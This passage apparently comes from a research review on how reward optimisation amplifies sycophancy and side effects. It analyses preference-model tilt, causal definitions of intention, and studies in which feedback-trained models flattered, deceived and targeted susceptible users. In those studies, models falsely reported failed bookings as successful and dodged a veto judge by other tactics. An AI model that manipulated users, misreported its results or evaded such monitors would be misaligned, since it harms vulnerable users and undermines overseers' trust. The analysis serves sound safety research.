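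*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example of this. Two outputs each appear 49% of the time, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and a third appears 2% of the time, with an acceptability of only 0.4. The reward combines acceptability with a spurious feature, and the rare output has enough of that feature to score highest. Of the two common outputs, the more acceptable one scores higher. A team that checked the reward on ordinary samples would therefore find that it tracked acceptability well, but strong optimisation would make the system produce mostly the worst output.

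The direction of an effect can also reverse as optimisation pressure rises. At low pressure, only average rewards matter, so agreement grows if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. At high pressure, the exponential weight makes a few very high scores outweigh all the rest. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreement first rises and then falls, because a few corrections score extremely well.

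The same construction with the groups swapped should worry a developer more. Every correction now earns 1, while 95% of agreeing responses earn 0 and the other 5% earn 4. Agreement earns 0.2 on average, and its share falls from 30% to 26% at β = 0.5, but then rises to 37% at β = 1 and 90% at β = 2. A team that tested the model after light training would conclude that the reward had reduced the problem.

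These calculations treat each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit rewarded in one context can appear in another where it isn't rewarded. OpenAI's goblins spread this way to samples without the Nerdy prompt. The third row of the table therefore shows only the reward's direct effect, and spillover from other prompts can still change the figure.

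### How raters' preferences enter the reward

Optimisation amplifies a tilt in the reward but doesn't create it. When developers train the reward model on human choices, the tilt comes from the choices. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the gap between two responses' rewards determines how often people prefer one to the other:

probability that people prefer y to y′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

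The reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that people choose y. The gap is 1 if they choose it 73% of the time and 0.4 if they choose it 60% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues test whether the reward favours agreement by looking at mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. A choice between two agreeing responses doesn't show whether raters prefer agreement to correction. They average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response over all mixed pairs and show that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, this average equals the mean reward for agreement minus the mean reward for correction.

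The first row of the table corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing response in 73% of mixed pairs, and the second to raters who choose it in 60%. At β = 3, a 60–40 preference is enough to raise agreement from 30% to 59%. The assistant can therefore become much more one-sided than the people it learned from, so the modest gaps that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in public preference data are only partly reassuring.

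A majority of votes for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive average gap, though, because a rare but overwhelming rejection counts heavily in log-odds. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are mild, and raters choose these over a correction 60% of the time. The tenth is dangerous, and raters choose it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so its mean reward is slightly below that of correction.

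At β = 1, training would then increase one kind of flattery, mild agreement, from 27% of responses to 37%, while reducing the other, dangerous agreement, from 3% to almost nothing. A developer who tested only for dangerous agreement would think the training had been very successful.

If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters badly, their votes predict the reward less closely. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward must still favour agreement if the raters' average log-odds of preferring agreement exceed a margin that allows for the model's error. For example, if all the true and predicted probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 20% and 80%, and the predictions are off by five percentage points on average, the margin is 0.31. Raters who prefer agreement at least 58% of the time on every mixed pair would exceed it.

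Raters may prefer the wrong answer because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens with thumbs-up clicks in a commercial product. Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, strongly prefer answers that agree with invalid moral claims. This fits the conjecture, but those voters differ from paid annotators in other ways.

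*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines a different bias, which comes from raters' state when they judge. It traces this bias through the same steps, from votes to reward to behaviour, and concludes that the size of the effect in real RLHF systems is still unknown.

Collecting more votes solves a different problem, the random errors a reward model makes when it is trained on few comparisons. Strong optimisation exploits these errors. In 2023 Gao and colleagues measured this by using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and training smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised against the smaller models, the scores given by the large model first rose and then fell.

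Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data to this picture. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, with up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million only about doubles the useful K, and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. A developer who allows much more movement than the data supports risks making the model worse.

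In this setting, the votes contain at most random noise, which averages out as more votes are collected. But if raters systematically prefer agreement, the reward model will learn that preference more accurately from a million votes than from a thousand.

### Does the tilt predict behaviour?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from an existing sycophancy test with a hint of the user's opinion added. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests the answer is yes. In others, the user objects to the model's first answer and asks if it is sure.

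The researchers generated 128 responses to each prompt, instructing the model to support the user in 64 and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average than the corrective ones. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user objected to an earlier answer.

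On most prompts, then, the reward favoured correction, and the theory predicts that optimisation will reduce sycophancy there. The researchers tested this by splitting the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, then applying best-of-N selection to a different model from the one that wrote the scored responses. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

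This is good evidence that the tilt is a property of the reward model and the prompt, and that it carries over from one model's responses to another's. It is weaker evidence about training, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to select the answers. They did find that a version of the second model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than its starting point, but they didn't split the prompts by tilt in that comparison.

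The 30–40% figure is also less reliable than the sign test. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so they may differ in confidence, warmth or length as well as in agreement. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured tilt could be a preference for an encouraging style. Commercial reward models are also often much larger than the ones tested. A few of the questions have no factual answer, such as one about the assistant's favourite colour, with blue as the suggested answer.

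The effect's selectivity also helps explain why Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues saw preference training raise sycophancy in some cases but not in others. If optimisation amplifies whatever bias the reward has, results should vary between developers who use different preference data. A model that already agrees most of the time before preference training also has less room to get worse.

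A developer can therefore measure the tilt toward agreement before training begins by scoring responses that agree with the user and responses that correct the user on the same prompts. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the amplification.

### Qualities that the objective leaves out

Under the covariance result, a behaviour with no connection to the reward does not change. An older theorem, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), has a much bleaker conclusion about anything the objective omits. The paper describes the world by a number of attributes, all of which a person values. The person gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. The paper proves that if the machine optimises this objective until it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

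The proof assumes that a constraint limits which states are possible, and that every attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes. That would improve the objective, so the machine could not yet have reached its best state.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100.

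Suppose no value can fall below zero and the system starts with revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total utility of 16. The designers then optimise for revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. As resources shift, the system may pass through the best possible state, where all four values are 5 and the total is 20. It ends with revenue and quality at about 7.1 and diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start. Someone who looked only at the first half of this process would think the objective was working.

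A second theorem shows that the damage can be unlimited if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Whichever incomplete objective the designers choose, fully optimising it then brings utility below any given level, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The two results are compatible because scarcity creates the correlation. Once the system has used up its resources, it can increase a rewarded attribute only by reducing an omitted one, so preserving the omitted one lowers its reward. Similarly, the robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gains reward by breaking a vase only because the vase is in its path. It would leave a vase in the corner of the room intact, however strongly it was optimised.

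How far the theorem applies to chat assistants depends on which of their qualities compete. A short answer has limited room for both reassurance and correction, and a correction may be less pleasant to read however the assistant words it. But the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained kept their mathematics scores, which suggests that warmth and mathematical ability don't compete. The theorem also concerns optimisation carried to its limit, whereas developers stop early and penalise movement away from the starting model. It shows that omitting a quality from the objective is dangerous when that quality competes with something the objective rewards, but it can't predict how much damage a given amount of training will do.

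### Models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for such side effects by training models to win over an audience. Two open models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign messages for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o mini, each with a different biography, chose between them.

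In the simpler of two training methods, the researchers fine-tuned the model on whichever of two messages most readers preferred, which amounts to training on the results of best-of-2 selection. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the readers thought of each message. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

After training on text feedback, Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of contests against the untrained model's, and Qwen's social media posts won 57.5%. The table shows the share of messages GPT-4o flagged for problems before and after this training. The last two columns show the relative change averaged over both models and both training methods, first with the original readers and then in a repeat where the readers had only demographic profiles.

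| Flagged behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Average change, biographies | Average change, demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +29% | +18% |
| Populist campaign language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +10% | +19% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | +25% | 0% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +71% | +9% |
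| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | +22% | −6% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from the 78 in the news article to 80.

The study's best-known figures are relative increases, which make the effects sound larger than they are. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing reported in the abstract is Llama's change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about 3 more flagged pitches among 1,024 products. The abstract pairs this with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, which raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. Its election figures likewise pair one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. The 189% increase in social media disinformation and the 7.5% gain in engagement do come from the same model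 and training method. That increase brought disinformation to 4.8% of posts and is the most substantial of the changes.

Llama's disinformation on social media fell while its posts became more popular. El and Zou present this as an exception to their general finding, but it is consistent with the view that optimisation works by selection. If Llama's invented details made its posts less appealing than its accurate ones, training would have removed some of them. Comparing how often flagged and unflagged posts won during training would test this explanation.

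Qwen's sales pitches are harder to explain. Misrepresentation rose under both methods, although the trained model won barely more often than before. Because the comparison is with an untrained model, some of the increase may come from fine-tuning on the model's own messages, regardless of which ones were selected. A control group trained on randomly chosen messages would separate this effect from the effect of selection. Chance is also a plausible explanation, since only 9 to 15 pitches per thousand were flagged.

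The evidence for the gains in popularity is stronger. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, and they preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the share the simulated buyers had predicted. However, the researchers did not train on human choices, and they note that real customers could recognise and punish a false claim, which simulated ones can't. They also validated the automatic checks on only 20 messages for each behaviour, and the check for unsafe encouragement missed 4 of the 10 cases that human reviewers identified.

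The most reliable results are the increases in populist language and product misrepresentation, which appeared on average with both kinds of reader. The other three results depended heavily on who was reading. A company that tests for a side effect with one group of customers therefore can't assume it will get the same result with another, even if the training objective is the same.

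## When does a side effect become a means for the trained system?

Training strengthens behaviour that earns reward, as well as behaviour that merely accompanies it. Suppose an assistant that comforts lonely users also makes some of them dependent on it. If their dependence only accompanies what earns the reward, the developer can prevent it without lowering the reward. If the dependence itself earns reward, preventing it lowers the reward, and further training will favour replies that make users dependent again.

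Rates of dependence can't distinguish these cases, because dependence may rise equally fast in both. The formal tests hold the harm fixed and check whether the behaviour still increases the system's reward.

### Intention as a reason for acting

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that people who act to bring about a result would have no reason to act if the result were already settled. In their definition, an agent who does a intends to affect a variable O if some alternative a′ becomes at least as good once O is fixed at the value that a would give it:

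average utility of a ≤ average utility of a′ when O keeps its value under a

In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. Fixing O erases the arrows leading into it, so a′ can no longer change O but can still change other variables.

In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were certain to die anyway, but he still would if Sibella were, so he intends to affect only whether Rufus dies. If Louis gained from both deaths, guaranteeing just one of them might not stop him, so the definition lets O belong to a larger set of variables, as long as every member of the set is needed.

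An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up taking. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the operation fails and the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an intended outcome must be the best of those the agent thought possible.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows that this addition can give the wrong answer. In its example, a recommender system earns reward when a user watches what it shows. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns a high reward whatever is on the screen. Because this is the best possible outcome, the earlier definition implies that the system intends the viewing that happens while the user sleeps, which it cannot influence. It also implies that the system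 does not intend the viewing that its choices cause.

Their own definition is that an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that another action would also cause it would make that action just as good. They fix the outcome only in the situations where it gave the agent a reason for its choice, which excludes the sleeping user. They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram contains a path of the form

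decision → outcome → utility

possibly with other variables in between. The converse is weaker. For any diagram with such a path, there are some numbers under which the agent intends the outcome, but the path alone does not prove that it does.

For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob gains nothing from the loss of the car, so Ward and colleagues class it as a side effect, no matter how certain he was that it would happen. Their definition deliberately leaves out oblique intention, the legal category that covers a man who bombs his own plane for the insurance, knowing that the people aboard will die.

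### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, had already defined a related property that belongs to the task and not to any particular agent's choice. Take a policy that is optimal for the task. Change one variable, X, to the value it would have had under some other decision d, and leave the policy's other effects as they were. If this changes the average utility, and the same is true of every optimal policy, the task contains an instrumental control incentive on X:

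average utility with X as it would be under d ≠ average utility

The condition is again that the diagram contains a path from the decision through X to utility. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a recommender earns reward for clicks. The posts it shows can change users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so changing those opinions may increase its reward. For instance, the clicks of a highly emotional user may be easier to predict. They note that the definition excludes side effects. Even if every optimal policy pushes X in the same direction, there is no incentive to control X without a path from X to utility.

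The incentive concerns what optimal behaviour would gain, while intention concerns why an agent chose its policy. A poorly trained system may never learn a strategy that its task would reward. The incentive is more useful early in development because a team can look for the path in the diagram before training anything. However, the team has to know what affects what, and the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is.

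### One harm under two rewards

A user writes to a companion app late at night after a quarrel with her sister. The assistant can send a soothing reply, taking her side and saying it is always there for her, or a candid one, sympathising but suggesting that she phone her sister. Suppose the soothing reply pleases 80% of such users and the candid one 60%, and that pleased users click thumbs-up. Suppose that 30% of users who get the soothing reply become dependent on the app, compared with 10% of those who get the candid one, and that dependent users open the app on 20 days of the following month and the others on 4.

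If the reward is the rating of that single reply, the diagram is

reply → pleasure → rating

reply → dependence

If the reward is the number of days on which the user returns, it becomes

reply → pleasure

reply → dependence → return visits

The table gives the average reward under each metric.

| | Thumbs-up for the reply | Days of use next month |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing reply | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| Candid reply | 0.6 | 5.6 |
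| Candid reply, but dependence stays at 30% | 0.6 | 8.8 |
| Soothing reply, but dependence stays at 10% | 0.8 | 5.6 |

The soothing reply scores higher on both metrics and makes 20 percentage points more users dependent under each. The third row tests for intention. When dependence is already at 30%, the candid reply still scores lower on ratings, so dependence is no reason to prefer the soothing reply there, but it scores as well as the soothing reply on return visits, so dependence is the whole reason under that metric. The last row tests for an incentive. Preventing the extra dependence doesn't lower ratings, but it reduces return visits by 3.2 days.

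The same harm is therefore a side effect for a system trained on ratings and a means for one trained on return visits, though the developer may not have wanted it in either case.

Real metrics can usually be raised in several ways. Suppose each pleased user also comes back on two extra days. The soothing reply now yields 10.4 days and the candid one 6.8. If dependence stayed at 30% under the candid reply, that reply would yield 10 days, still fewer than the soothing one. It matches the soothing reply only if pleasure also stays at 80%. The definition therefore counts both pleasure and dependence as intended, like the two deaths from which Louis gains, even though dependence accounts for 3.2 days of the gap and pleasure for only 0.4.

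A company that uses ratings can also end up selecting for dependence without anyone planning it. If the company credits a reply with every thumbs-up the user gives over the next month, a user who returns on 20 days has five times as many chances to click as one who returns on 4. Or the company might train on single ratings but release whichever version retains more users in an A/B test. Dependence then helps a version get released, although it never affected the training reward. Meta's reward model for Love reactions, by contrast, scored single messages, so a user's later attachment couldn't raise a message's score.

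### Where the verdict depends on the diagram

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that whether someone intends an effect can depend on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can pull a lever to send it onto a loop where it will hit one man and stop. If the diagram has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death. If one variable covers both, the person intends the death as well.

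A company could use the same move to relabel a harm. It could split dependence into a habit of opening the app, which produces visits, and a withdrawal from friends, which supposedly doesn't, and then call the withdrawal a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a single variable when the agent can't imagine one thing without the other. A developer can also test the split by changing the app so that users stay in touch with their friends. If they still visit just as often, the split is fair. If visits fall because users now spend their evenings with friends, the withdrawal was helping to produce the reward.

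Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on the alternative. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative was having no job, but only the second if it was a job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents. For a trained assistant, a sensible alternative is the reply that the starting model would usually have given, because comparing the two replies shows what training gained by moving away from it.

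A harm can be serious even if it has no path to reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove such paths from training, but warns that the resulting system may still affect the protected variable systematically. Removing the incentive is enough only if the harm is hard to cause by accident, and the paper compares a suitable variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but not when someone fumbles with it. Dependence is fairly easy to cause by accident, since the system trained on ratings in the example makes just as many users dependent without any incentive to.

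### Training on the approval of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when users reward a model for harmful replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, and about 128,000 opening situations written by another model. After each conversation, a language model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with the updated model.

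In each of the four settings, the simulated feedback could reward bad conduct. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medicines from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid being caught.

Williams and colleagues describe the feedback well enough for a reader to sort the resulting harms by their place on a causal diagram, though they do not do so themselves.

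| Setting | What the model learned to do | On the path to reward | Not on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Encourage drinking, theft and other conduct the user already wanted | The user's sense of support | The later drinking or theft |
| Help with bookings, where the booking tool always failed | Say the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it | The user's ignorance of the error | Arriving without a ticket |
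| Advice on trying something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks | The harmful act, which the simulated user then enjoyed | Lasting damage |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with any view | The user's pleasure at the agreement | A hardening of the view |

The user's harmful act itself raised the reward only in the advice setting. The therapy-style conversations ended after a single reply, so nothing the user did afterwards could affect the rating. In those conversations, the encouragement was a means of winning approval, and the drinking or theft it encouraged was a foreseeable side effect.

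### How the model came to target susceptible users

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also trained models on mixed populations. Some simulated users were susceptible, meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded good advice. The model saw a short profile of each user, and the profiles of susceptible users included traits such as being easily convinced by the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful conduct in that group and behaved properly with the others.

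A simplified calculation shows why profiles matter so much. Suppose susceptible users rate harmful encouragement 1 and good advice 0, and everyone else does the reverse. Encouragement then gets a higher expected rating only with users who are more likely than not to be susceptible. When 2% of users are susceptible, the odds against any given user being susceptible are 49 to 1, so the model needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest. A vague hint in someone's wording won't be enough, but a trait found only in susceptible users' profiles will be, however rare those users are.

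The clue can be unrelated to gullibility. A follow-up used equal numbers of both types of user, whose profiles differed only in favourite colour. The model learned to encourage harmful conduct in users who liked red but not in those who liked blue, and it learned this faster than it had with the gullible traits. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

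In another follow-up, both types of user opened with identical messages and had no distinguishing profile, so the model could distinguish them only by their responses. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. Paid annotators are safer in this respect because a model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share.

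### Why the remedies failed

The researchers mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. A likely reason is that the safety data came from other conversations, so the model could learn to behave well there and still exploit susceptible users. The extra data did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so those scores overstated how much safer it had become.

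They also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they tried using vetoed replies as negative examples. Vetoes often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that the judge let through.

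In the booking setting, the vetoes stopped the model from claiming that bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to make the user doubt the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. One would expect this when a harm is a means, because blocking one form of the harm doesn't remove the incentive for it. Users still gave low ratings when they heard about the error, so any reply that hid it from them could still earn reward.

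### How far the experiment generalises

The experiment shows that targeting can arise from ordinary feedback training, but not how often it does. The researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail and for harmful acts to lead to better ratings. They also wrote the instructions for susceptible users' feedback, so the 2% result applies to real users only if a similar minority of them would reward the same replies. But they found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it is not limited to one small model.

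Evidence involving people supports parts of the account. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions. They also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This pattern is suggestive, but a handful of cases can't show whether the training was responsible.

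Safety violations rose only modestly in Meta's experiment with real users' feedback. This weighs against the simulated results, but not conclusively, because an average over test prompts could stay almost flat even if the system treated a small group much worse.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India, in which some decisions had real stakes. The study measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from whether people's beliefs and decisions change. The separate measures matter because a model can try to manipulate people and fail, or change their minds without manipulating them. The experiments evaluate how models behave towards people and do not compare reward metrics in training, so they complement the work of Williams and colleagues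 but do not replicate it.

### Does the system intend what training selected?

A harm on the path to reward is a means in the training task, but that doesn't establish that the trained system produces the harm in order to get the reward. Ward and colleagues offer a test for this from behaviour alone. An outcome counts as intended if the system changes its behaviour once someone guarantees that outcome. They prove that this test agrees with their definition of intention based on reasons, provided that the system always finds the best policy after any change in its surroundings and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better.

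GPT-4 passed a simple version of the test. Ward and colleagues instructed it to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped if the user had already mentioned bananas but continued if the user mentioned an apple, so the most natural description of GPT-4's behaviour is that it aimed at the word "banana" and not at just any fruit. However, this goal came from the prompt, not from a reward that had shaped the model during training.

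Training that selects for one behaviour can produce another, as happened with an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In the usual version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers rewarded the agent for getting the coin during training, then placed the coin directly in front of it. The agent kept running to the end of the level. Training had selected it for getting the coin, but getting the coin was not enough to guide its behaviour. Agents trained with coins in many different places went for the coin wherever it was.

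This gives some support to both sides. Chat assistants train on varied conversations, and a model that has to win approval from many kinds of people may learn to pursue approval itself, since no single habit would work everywhere. But where a simple cue reliably predicts reward, a habit is enough. The model that encouraged users who liked red may have learned little more than a link between that colour and encouragement, and would not have needed to predict how those users would react.

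The booking result looks like better evidence of an aim, because the model found a new tactic when the old one was no longer available, but it found that tactic through a new round of training. The training process and the finished model can both adapt, and Ward and colleagues' test can give a different result for each. Guaranteeing the outcome and retraining mainly tests what training selects, while guaranteeing it in a prompt to the finished model tests the model itself.

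A developer who knows that training selected a harm can infer that more training on the same reward will probably preserve or restore it, but not that the released assistant will look for new ways to cause the harm when a user or a safeguard blocks it.

### Evidence that could decide

A tester could tell the finished model in the companion app, which was trained on return visits, that the user will open the app every evening next month whatever happens. If its replies then stop including assurances that it is always there for her, and an irrelevant guarantee, such as that she will see her dentist, has no such effect, that is some evidence that the assurances were a means of getting visits. If the guarantee about visits changes nothing, the model may be giving the assurances out of habit, or it may not have taken the guarantee into account.

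A more informative test would reverse which messages bring the user back. Suppose she says that soothing messages make her close the app, while blunt ones bring her back. A model with a soothing habit would keep soothing her or politely adjust its tone. A model that aimed to increase visits should become blunter, and more readily than when she says that bluntness helps her but makes her use the app less. The comparison is necessary because an assistant that just follows users' stated preferences would also become blunter.

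Such prompts can mislead in other ways. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Any sentence telling the model that an outcome is guaranteed also gives it other information, so testers need to vary the wording.

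The model's written reasoning is also evidence, but it is weak. Williams and colleagues gave a model trained with 10% susceptible users a private scratchpad, then compared its reasoning about the same person when that person was given different character traits. The model almost never reasoned its way out of a harmful reply. It nearly always justified the harm as good for the user, often while planning to deceive them, and only rarely gave an openly harmful motive. But the researchers had not used written reasoning during training, and other studies have found that such text can misreport how a model reaches its answer. The justifications could reflect a plan, or they could be excuses for a reply the model was going to give anyway.

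Researchers could get stronger evidence by looking inside the network for activity that predicts whether a user will approve of a reply, then changing that activity to see whether the reply changes. If the activity only tracked a familiar cue, such as a liking for red, the habit explanation would be more likely. If it tracked expected approval in users with unfamiliar traits, and changing it changed whether the model encouraged them, there would be good reason to say that the model was harming users to win their approval.

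## How can the training objective account for a foreseen side effect?

A team that expects training on thumbs-up ratings to make its assistant agree with false beliefs can account for this before training begins. It can penalise such agreement, cap how often it occurs, stop it from earning reward, or ask raters for a better judgement. It can also word the training prompts so that the model is less likely to do the same in other contexts. These methods all require the team to recognise or at least describe the side effect, and most can also suppress good behaviour that resembles it.

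### Putting a price on the effect

The simplest price applies to confident guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c marks. A model that is right with probability p then gains by answering only if

p > c / (1 + c)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 mark and "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 mark, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. If it loses 3, the threshold rises to 75%, and if it loses 9, "I don't know" scores better on average at any confidence below 90%. The developer therefore has to decide how sure an assistant should be before it answers, and set the deduction to match.

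Agreement with a false belief is harder to price, because the right penalty depends on how much reward the agreement earns. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from increasing it. For each prompt x in which the user signals a false belief, the developer subtracts λ(x) from the reward of every agreeing response, where

λ(x) = (1/β) × log(m¹/m⁰)

if this is positive, and zero otherwise. Here m¹ is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m⁰ is the same average over its corrections.

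The formula follows from the odds of agreement, which training multiplies by m¹/m⁰ and the penalty multiplies by exp(−βλ). These factors cancel when exp(βλ) equals m¹/m⁰. In the antibiotics example, where agreement earns 1 and correction earns 0, m¹ is exp(β) and m⁰ is 1, so λ is 1. A penalty of 1 therefore keeps agreement at 30% under any amount of pressure. Without it, agreement would reach 76% at β = 2.

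"Smallest" here means that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, this one has the lowest KL divergence from the model that the uncorrected reward would have produced. The penalty scales down the probability of every agreeing response to a prompt by the same factor, so training still makes clear corrections more likely relative to muddled ones, and the model keeps most of what it learned from the ratings.

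The formula's penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing during preference training. Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy was already present before that training, so a developer may want a larger penalty. In the example, a penalty of 2 at β = 2 would reduce agreement to about 5%.

The right penalty can also change with optimisation pressure. In the earlier case, every correction earns 1, while 5% of agreeing responses earn 4 and the rest earn nothing. The formula gives a penalty of zero at β = 0.5 but about 1.5 at β = 2. A team that sets the penalty after a light trial run could find it too small to work in the full run.

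Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. However, agreement can still change a lot on individual prompts. Suppose the reward for agreeing is 2 higher on half the prompts and no higher on the rest, and the model initially agrees 30% of the time on both halves. At β = 1, a penalty of about 1.2 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 49% on the first half and falls to 11% on the second.

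### What an imperfect detector misses

The penalty depends on software that can recognise agreement, including when it is implicit or takes the form of a selective answer. Suppose the detector misses some forms of agreement, which make up a fifth of agreeing responses. If 30% of all responses originally agreed, the forms it catches made up 24% and the forms it misses made up 6%. At β = 2, a penalty of 1 cancels the reward for the forms it catches, but training multiplies the weight of the forms it misses by 7.4.

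| Response | Before training | Weight after training and penalty | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement the detector catches | 24% | 24.0 | 17% |
| Agreement the detector misses | 6% | 44.3 | 32% |
| Correction | 70% | 70.0 | 51% |

Agreement reaches about 49%, much lower than 76% but still well above the starting rate. The forms that the detector misses grow from 20% to about 65% of all agreement. A team that checked its work with the same detector would count only the 17% that the detector catches and conclude that agreement had fallen.

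Raising the penalty enough to eliminate every response the detector catches would still leave agreement at about 39%. Once β exceeds about 1.6, no penalty on the detected responses can keep agreement down to 30%. The developer has to improve the detector or reduce the pressure.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had earlier tried something similar in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic responses from a reward model's internal activity. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward.

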